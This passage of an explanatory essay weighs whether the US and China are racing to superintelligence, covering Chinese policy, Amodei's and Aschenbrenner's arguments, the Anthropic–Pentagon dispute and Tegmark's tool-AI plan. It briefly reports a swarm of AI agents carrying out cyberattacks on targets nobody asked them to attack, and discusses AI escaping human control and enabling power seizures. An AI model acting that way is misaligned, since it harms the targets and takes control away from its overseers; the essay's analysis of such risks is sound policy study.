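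Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the fullest case that the race is a fiction. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, examined what the Chinese government had published and funded since ChatGPT's release. The most important document was a 2024 resolution on reform, which Xi Jinping helped to draft. It concentrates on economic development and on technologies that China cannot yet make for itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in an AGI project. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers think current methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

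"When the chips are down" (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the Americans who spread the story that China was racing to superintelligence. It traces warnings about China through newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns, and compares them with what each company wanted from the government. One of the four also presented much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

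AI companies and investors have cited competition with China when seeking money or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

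People can profit from a true claim, so this evidence reveals more about American politics than about China. Some of the people who made the claim were also sincere. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had studied dangers to human survival at Oxford and had nothing to sell. Judging whether they were right requires evidence about what China was doing.

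### What Chinese officials mean by AGI

The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when it stressed developing the technology. The phrase is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many kinds of task. A couple of months later, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained the phrase in the more modest sense and said the technology was at an early stage.

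In April 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, a debate about evidence of this kind between an imaginary Believer and an imaginary Skeptic. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about human-level AI in 2023, so China's leaders must have discussed it too. The Skeptic points out that the industry ministry then put AGI into a funding round together with the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects the ministry described were to build data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

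The Believer's best quotation comes from Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Skeptic can quote someone more senior, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's new commission on science and technology. Ding said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, and public statements alone cannot show which of them is right.

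ChinaTalk found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government, and saw no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI within years. It named two signs that would change its assessment: the state or big investors pooling scattered resources into one effort, and a change of tone in public.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks Chinese planners are more serious than that. Beijing and other local governments have had AGI initiatives since 2020, and Johnson argues that the national "AI+" plan of August 2025 added targets linked to AGI to China's modernisation programme. Transformer reports that the same plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Both could be right if Johnson counts goals that the planners stated in other words. The plan's best-known numbers are adoption targets of more than 70% penetration for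 new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Those numbers suggest that the government wants to use AI widely, but Johnson warns against concluding that it lacks interest in the frontier. In Johnson's reading, Chinese leaders think breakthroughs and widespread use support each other. Similarly, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes general AI as a key strategic goal of intense research in both China and America. In a later article, CSET agreed that China was ahead of America in spreading AI through society, but objected to commentators who inferred that China had lost interest in AGI.

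CSET's work also exposes a weakness in the Skeptic's method of counting chips. Chip counts are a good test of whether a country is trying to reach AGI by training ever larger language models, but several leading Chinese scientists doubt that approach will work. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. China could therefore be pursuing AGI seriously without building a giant cluster. But it would then be pursuing something different from what Aschenbrenner feared, and there is little sign that anyone in China expects this kind of AGI to arrive suddenly and decide who rules the world.

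### DeepSeek and the companies

The best evidence that anyone in China is racing comes from its companies. DeepSeek, a lab funded entirely by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on the day of Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. R1 seemed to rival much more expensive American models, and David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, cited it as proof that the president had been right to repeal Biden's rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

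Alibaba is far larger than either company. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, also calls AGI the ultimate goal. He argues that because wages make up about half of the world economy, machines that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he went further and described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they acknowledge the contrary signs, citing an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

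Chinese executives disagree with one another too. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. According to ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, a popular Chinese online guide to AGI profiled 26 leading figures in AI with a quotation from each, and only two of the quotations discussed AGI, although many of the people believed in it. But AGI is not a marginal subject in China. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a summit called AGI-Next, with speakers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

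None of this shows what the state wants. Within weeks of R1's release, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, which the Believer considers a turning point. The Skeptic notes that manufacturers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that in its work report afterwards the government promised wide use of large models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers. If Liang went to ask for an AGI programme, he doesn't seem to have got one.

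### Money and chips

Spending is harder to fake than speeches, and two large Chinese commitments were much smaller than their American counterparts. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, at an event attended by the main economic ministries. That is about $28 billion a year, and it covers robots, new materials, drones and biological manufacturing as well as AI models. Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced the same month, was meant to spend $100 billion a year on computing alone. Alibaba then promised 380 billion yuan over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That is $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion that Amazon spent in 2024.

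The gap could mean that China does not want to race, or that it can't. The Believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls had not stopped them from buying them. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across many small data centres and left many of them underused. The Skeptic thinks nobody in China had enough faith in AGI to bring the chips together.

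This is good evidence that there is no secret state project, since such a project would concentrate chips. It is weaker evidence that the companies are not racing. Liang has said that access to chips is his biggest obstacle, and a laboratory in his position would look unhurried from outside even if it badly wanted to win. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Some of their apparent restraint may therefore come from these shortages, and it could disappear if America sold China more chips.

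### Alexander and the fast follower

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist widely read by people who worry about AI, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) that the evidence fit a single strategy, in which China was a "fast follower". He thought America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power was worth a lead of one to two years. China expected to need ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it would stay close by smuggling chips and copying methods, and would try to win by putting somewhat weaker AI into factories, drones and weapons while the best American models answered questions in data centres.

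Alexander inferred from this that Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, since believers would hardly be so relaxed about America getting there a year or two before them. He thought Liang was an exception, but one that mattered little. American technology companies can pay for enormous data centres themselves, so their chief executives' beliefs are enough to start a race. DeepSeek is much poorer, so a similar effort in China would need the government to lead it.

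Alexander was mainly interested in American regulation. He estimated that the safety laws under discussion would add perhaps 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold. He thought selling advanced chips to China would matter far more. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if America allowed the sales.

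Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He thought Alexander had underestimated how much regulation slows organisations down, because its effects go beyond the salaries of the people who enforce it. He also questioned the claim about China, on which much of Alexander's argument rested. Krishnan argued that Chinese officials do not always reveal what they are working on, and that China now leads the world in electric cars, solar panels and other industries where it might once have seemed a follower. The Communist Party also has a long record of moving capital quickly, and often too much of it, into anything it decides is strategic. He therefore called Chinese disbelief in AGI "an unstable parameter". If an American laboratory made a breakthrough, the news would get out, and Chinese leaders could change their minds.

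Krishnan's objection is essentially a less dramatic version of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Alexander's evidence cannot rule it out, because he based his account of Chinese strategy mostly on personal conversations, which show only what people believed at the time. The Party could change its mind and redirect money in a month, but Alexander estimates that it could not compete seriously in chips before about 2035. A sudden Chinese sprint would therefore depend heavily on stolen models and American chips, and America has some control over both.

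### China's conduct in 2026

AI now does most of the programming at leading American companies, which was the first of Aschenbrenner's triggers. China's response so far falls well short of the crash programme he predicted. Its five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording too cautious to commit the government to any particular approach.

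The plan does give the central government more say over where data centres go, according to the *Forum* on the plan from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. This resembles one of the signs ChinaTalk told its readers to watch for, but the purpose seems to be to reduce waste. Local officials had been building data centres to meet targets, often without enough electricity or customers. The planners also want organisations to make more use of cloud services. Chinese organisations had moved only about 28% of their computing to the cloud, by one state-backed estimate, compared with about 60% in America.

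Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was pursuing "a different approach to AI", although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talked about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this approach with an America "obsessed" with the race to AGI. But Trump's cabinet has kept talking about a race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* includes clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that America could not lose "the AI arms race".

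Abroad, China presents itself as a provider of AI to countries that America neglects. After an earlier Politburo session on AI, Xi was reported as calling the technology a potential "global public good". Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on that session linked the phrase to China's promises to help developing countries. In July 2025, Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance, calling for safe and controllable AI. Xi gave the keynote speech at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed up to WAICO, a new body headquartered in the city.

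Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as an infrastructure and training project aimed at poorer countries. No major Western democracy joined, and it runs alongside the United Nations' own talks on AI. It could give China influence over the standards other countries adopt, which fits very well with the claim that China competes in AI. WAICO does not deal with superintelligence, so it is poor evidence that China wants joint limits on it. It is also poor evidence that China is racing for dominance, because a government that expected to rule through superintelligence would have little reason to hand out AI models and training first.

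China has shown some signs of greater secrecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Asia Society cites reports that the government was considering limits on exporting advanced Chinese models, though the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing theirs. The government could want such limits for commercial reasons, or because it has begun to see the models as strategic assets.

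In an October 2026 review, Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Reports on Chinese research support this conclusion. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the belief in San Francisco and Washington that whoever automates AI research first will win, and judges that China is not close to automating it.

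### What was China reacting to?

China has become more interested in advanced AI since 2017, even without sprinting to superintelligence. If Futerman's fear of a self-fulfilling race is right, some of that interest should be a response to American talk of a contest. It could also be a response to American export controls or to the technology itself.

| When | What China did | What had happened shortly before |
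|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The government set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. | DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of Go. |
| Spring 2023 | The Politburo first stressed general AI. | America had restricted chip sales in October 2022, and ChatGPT had come out in November. |
| Summer 2023 | China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips. | The chip controls were less than a year old. |
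| January and February 2025 | The Bank of China and Alibaba announced large investments, and Xi met Liang. | DeepSeek had released R1, and OpenAI had announced Stargate. |
| July and August 2025 | The government published its plans for global governance and for AI+. | Trump had published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race. |

Advances in AI explain most of the timing of China's actions. The Chinese government set its 2030 goal seven years before "Situational Awareness" was published, and China's first local AGI initiatives began four years before it. The Politburo's new phrase followed ChatGPT, and the meetings of early 2025 followed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

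The effect of export controls is clearer in China's chip policy. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes China's limits on gallium and germanium as retaliation. Phenomenal World judges that the American restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. However, China had already set up its first big chip investment fund in 2014, so the controls strengthened an existing policy. They may also have made it harder for China to build the large clusters that an AGI race would need. If so, they pushed China both towards self-sufficiency and away from such a race.

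Evidence that American rhetoric influenced China is the hardest to find. Because so much happened in January 2025, nobody could separate China's reaction to Stargate or to talk of an "AI war" from its excitement about DeepSeek. Neither ChinaTalk nor Transformer cites a Chinese official who gave an American essay as a reason to speed up.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. She was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark about a presidential document, and it concerns the standing of Chinese safety advocates rather than the speed of Chinese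 AI.

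## Would a victory by democracies protect democracy?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence if it ever had it, so evidence that China is not racing to build it would not reassure them for long. They justify an American victory by comparing it with a Chinese one. That comparison favours racing only if Americans, at least, would still live in a democracy after an American victory.

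### The case against a dictator's victory

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that robot soldiers who never mutinied could make a dictator's rule permanent. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a fuller version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI would let a dictator rule without relying on people who might refuse his orders. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen around. Surveillance systems could read all the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An AI agent that had known someone for years could reshape their opinions, and a "virtual Bismarck" could advise the ruler on strategy.
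2. A government that was far enough ahead could also dominate other countries. Amodei compares this to a war between humans and mice.
3. China has the clearest path to this outcome. It is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs.
4. Only comparably powerful AI can defend against these tools, so democracies need to have it, and no autocracy should get there first.

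Critics accept much of this. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided America stays liberal and democratic. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei does more to assert the danger of a Chinese lead than to demonstrate it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

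The magazine Current Affairs argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people and does not make that government a threat to anyone else. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI repression in China, and he wants to prevent that too. He writes that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still crush its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

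But an American lead would do little for people in China. The Party already uses AI to watch its citizens, and being a year behind would not stop it. Amodei thinks chip controls can delay China by a few years at most. The case for racing therefore depends mainly on the danger to other countries, which in turn depends on whether superintelligence could overcome their nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks it probably couldn't. Amodei is unsure. He suggests that a country might fall to propaganda and surveillance without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He admits this may not be feasible, but thinks too much is at stake to rely on deterrence.

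### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman point out that if the first superintelligence could overpower any foreign state, it could also overpower its own. A company, a project leader or some part of the national security establishment would control it, and that small group would have such an advantage over everyone else in the country that a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Aschenbrenner's account of a dictator's robot army helps explain why. Soldiers who might refuse an illegal order are a check on American presidents too, and a robot army would remove that check.

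Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution and "the wisdom of the Framers", who divided power between branches of government so that each could restrain the others. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any such limits could hold against a source of power as great as superintelligence. If those limits failed, the best Americans could hope for might be an enlightened despot.

They say a solution would require a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Political philosophers and the public, as well as engineers, would need to work out those principles, and a race leaves little time for that. Secrecy makes it harder still, because the security that Aschenbrenner wants against Chinese spies would also keep out most of the people who might object to how the government was using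 the project.

This objection lowers the value of winning alone (*w* in the trust dilemma), but it does not make a Chinese victory as good as an American one. If America had a 50% chance of remaining a democracy after an American victory and a 5% chance after a Chinese one, anyone who had to choose between them should still prefer the American victory. The objection is stronger if neither country has to build superintelligence yet and America would have, say, a 90% chance of remaining a democracy in the meantime.

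The objection does not depend on superintelligence giving the United States a decisive advantage over other countries. Even if nuclear weapons protected China, as Fearon expects, American citizens would have no such protection from their own government.

In 2024 Amodei was hopeful that AI could make courts in democracies more impartial and help detect police abuses. He also wrote that the entente would require "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick", but he did not explain what would restrain the decision-makers if they were unwise.

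By January 2026 Amodei was more worried. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize or abuse power, and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of both AI companies like his own and other autocracies with large data centres. He writes that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government might get around the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence services from turning on its citizens. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies may need them for defence, but he fears that a handful of people could one day command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

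Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes ways to address these worries. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and a judge or legal panel might hold an off switch. The government could not use such weapons against Americans or buy their personal data from private companies for bulk analysis. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

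The first of these proposals is close to what Katzke and Futerman asked for. But Congress would have to pass the laws, and Amodei complains in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act, while powerful AI may be only a year or two away.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon came into open conflict over military use of Claude, an early test of how a democratic government and an AI company share this kind of power. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The previous December, Chhabra (2025) had testified to the Senate for Anthropic that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first.

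President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, using an authority that the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

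Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider government ban on Claude in late March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. Under the two rulings, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, Anthropic could not win defence contracts and contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies could keep using it.

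Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three appeals judges at a hearing in May questioned whether a court could legally second-guess Hegseth. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) covers both sides' arguments in more detail. The government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might announce "new red lines" later. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that didn't trust the model could stop buying it.

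Judge Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage. But Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, soon announced that the designation still stood.

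Aschenbrenner could take some comfort from the fact that a company defied the president and a judge took its side. But the ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the Pentagon did not back down even after the ruling. In an intelligence explosion, six months might be long enough for whoever controlled the AI to put themselves beyond the reach of any court.

The government also had a reasonable argument. Unlike the president, Amodei was not elected. A company that decides what the armed forces may do with a decisive technology holds some of the unaccountable power that Katzke and Futerman warn about. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In June he wrote that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should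 go further.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon only because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and other customers. In Aschenbrenner's national project, the people who built the AI would have much less power to refuse. Amodei's preference for private companies preserves this check, but only a weak one, because the government can turn to a more willing competitor.

### "Eternal 1991" in Beijing and Moscow

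Leaders in Moscow and Beijing could easily read a plan for an "eternal 1991" as a plan to bring them down. Amodei uses 1991 to stand for the triumph of liberal democracy, but it was also the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Vladimir Putin has called that collapse the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century, and Xi has told Party officials to learn from it so that China can avoid the same fate.

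Katzke and Futerman write that such language gives China and Russia "clear reason to be worried for their security" and could help provoke a preventive attack. They add that Chinese strategists rely on each side remaining vulnerable to the other, even if one is stronger. The "robust military superiority" Amodei wants could end this mutual vulnerability.

Other parts of Amodei's plan would alarm them further. In "Machines of Loving Grace", he imagines every dissident carrying an AI with superhuman versions of the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. In January 2026 he added that democracies' intelligence services should use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raised the possibility that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists.

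This makes the later offer of shared benefits less attractive. Ordinary people in China might gain enormously from new medicines and faster growth, but the Party's leaders would have to accept the deal from a coalition that hoped to see them fall. The June 2026 version is gentler in one respect, since each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. But members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Party could not join without giving up some of the methods it uses to stay in power.

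Beijing's response to a later essay suggests how its leaders interpret Amodei's views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower AI development and, eventually, coordination with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and that America should keep restricting chip sales. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

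In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. The article quoted Amodei as saying China has "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but left out that he was comparing it with other autocracies. In Russia, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) repeated the Chinese criticism.

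Chinese state media would probably have attacked any American who called for chip controls, so their anger is weak evidence that Amodei's wording made a difference. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that it did, and that China is unlikely to negotiate now that Amodei has labelled it a grave danger. Politer language would not answer a question raised by Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's point of view, it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while America was restricting China's access to computing power.

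Some Chinese commentators now distrust American calls for caution. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that Chinese experts think Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse are both trying to contain China.

### Who belongs to the coalition?

Amodei's strategy needs democracies to act together, partly because America does not control the whole supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic put the need for democratic societies to lead in AI ahead of its other concerns. But the democracies at the summit disagreed. France and India signed the closing declaration, as did China, while the United States and Britain refused.

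The disagreements went well beyond AI. In January 2026, Trump threatened several European allies with tariffs for opposing an American takeover of Greenland, a Danish territory. He then withdrew the threat. A Danish official might reasonably wonder whether overwhelming American military superiority would make Denmark safer.

In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition that would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that meet its standards. Members would share chips freely and defend one another against hostile AI. They would also need safeguards similar to those he wants for America. But by his own account, American law still allows the government to buy and analyse its citizens' data in bulk. If the coalition applied its rules strictly, America, which would be its most powerful member, would have to change its laws to qualify. If it made an exception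 for America, autocracies could reasonably call it an ordinary military alliance.

Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* accepts Amodei's estimate of the danger but argues that a response to risks this large must extend beyond the coalition. It calls for giving the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one group of countries. Amodei would eventually like the whole world to join the coalition, but under standards that the founding democracies had set.

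### How Amodei's position changed

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei published "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", which argued that chip controls had become even more important. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too. He said that whether it could continue would depend on how many chips it could get. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued instead that America's rational response to R1 was to collaborate with China.

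Amodei still firmly opposes selling chips to China. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. In September Amodei predicted that tighter restrictions would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

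His view of slowing down has changed much more. In January 2026 he wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop without a means of enforcing an agreement. He thought democracies could at most slow down slightly, using the time gained from chip controls.

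In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects and consistent with what Amodei had said before. The essay made Mowshowitz slightly more positive about Anthropic. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* wondered what evidence would cause China to stop, and how Amodei could find it.

By September, Amodei had concluded that AI companies had to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach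 researchers much.

He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that everyone complied.

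On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote that America should pause AI development only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he also doubted that such a pause would last and preferred other ways of slowing AI, including national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

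In 2024 Amodei expected China to accept terms after the democracies had gained the advantage. He now wants to seek an agreement during the race, which is much closer to what his critics had asked for, but he still wants America to extend its lead in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" and accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war.

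Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei wanting America to have an overwhelming lead in AI while warning that AI could escape human control. He asks why we should assume that America will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other kind of national strength. Amodei's answer is to use the lead to go more slowly. Chinese leaders would then have to accept limits on their own AI while America used chip controls to keep them behind.

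## What did the critics propose instead, and could it work?

Amodei now wants to try to reach an agreement with China but doubts that it would last. Aschenbrenner gave the strongest reason for that doubt in 2024, when he argued that both governments will be tempted to break a treaty on superintelligence if a lead of a few months is decisive.

His comparison with nuclear weapons shows why such a treaty would be harder to keep than ordinary arms control. If two countries each keep 5,000 warheads and one secretly builds another 100, that country has only 2% more than before, and its rival can still destroy it. A ban on superintelligence is like a promise by both countries to keep no warheads, in which case secretly building 100 would give the cheating country a monopoly.

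Situational Awareness also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the main naval powers' battleships, as a case where disarmament during rapid change made things less stable. But Japan did not announce its withdrawal until the end of 1934. An AI treaty that held that long would outlast the ten-year delay some critics now propose.

Whether a breakout succeeds depends on how long it takes and how soon other countries notice. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. A treaty on superintelligence would need a similar margin, unless governments came to believe that breaking out was against their own interests. Tegmark hoped to persuade them of that.

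### Tool AI

Tegmark's alternative to the entente begins with each country acting alone. He defines "tool AI" as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He thinks it could provide almost everything people hope for from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. His plan has four steps:

1. Each government sets binding safety standards for AI, for the same selfish reasons that it regulates medicines, aeroplanes and restaurant food. Harmless products face few rules and dangerous ones face many.
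2. Companies build and sell any tool that meets the standards, as fast as they like.
3. AGI stays off the market until its makers can show, with numbers, that they can control it. For comparison, Tegmark puts the accepted failure rate of a jet engine below 0.0001% per hour, and the accepted risk of a reactor meltdown below 0.0001% per year. Because uncontrolled AGI could do so much harm, the rules would cover developing it as well as selling it.
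4. American and Chinese regulators bring their standards into line, as regulators of medicines and aircraft have done. The two governments then press other countries to adopt the standards, so that companies cannot escape to places with weak laws.

A company that learned to control AGI could make a fortune, so the rules would reward safety research. Tegmark thinks the wait would be worthwhile even if learning to control AGI took a couple of decades.

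The plan needs no treaty at the start, so there would be none for a country to break. But its standard is so demanding that it amounts to a ban for now. Even 10%, the low end of Amodei's estimates of the danger, is 100,000 times the yearly risk that Tegmark gives for a reactor.

Several readers objected to Tegmark's definition of "tool AI". When one mentioned arguments that tool AI is no safer than other kinds, Tegmark answered that he had defined it as controllable, so it would be illegal to release anything without a numerical guarantee. The reader replied that this use of the term was confusing, because "tool AI" suggests to most people something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself, while Tegmark's definition would also cover an AI agent that worked alone, as long as somebody could control it. The reader concluded that the plan was little more than advice to build AI safely.

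Another reader asked how that would apply to o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, since nobody could offer a numerical guarantee for it. If language models fail the test, tool AI includes only specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a bigger problem in 2026, when AI agents write much of the leading companies' software. A strict standard would take away products that people use every day, but a loose one would allow agents that help build their own successors.

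Controllable assistants raise a similar difficulty. A reader pointed out that a harmless but very capable assistant could write the code for a dangerous AI if asked. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants of this kind and allow more limited ones. He did not say where regulators should draw the line, and asked the reader to suggest standards.

A government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while its army pursued AGI in secret. Tegmark answers that no government would want a machine it could not control. This rules out secret development only by leaders who already share his view of the danger. Other leaders would want a way to check what their rivals were doing.

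### Bans and limits on computing power

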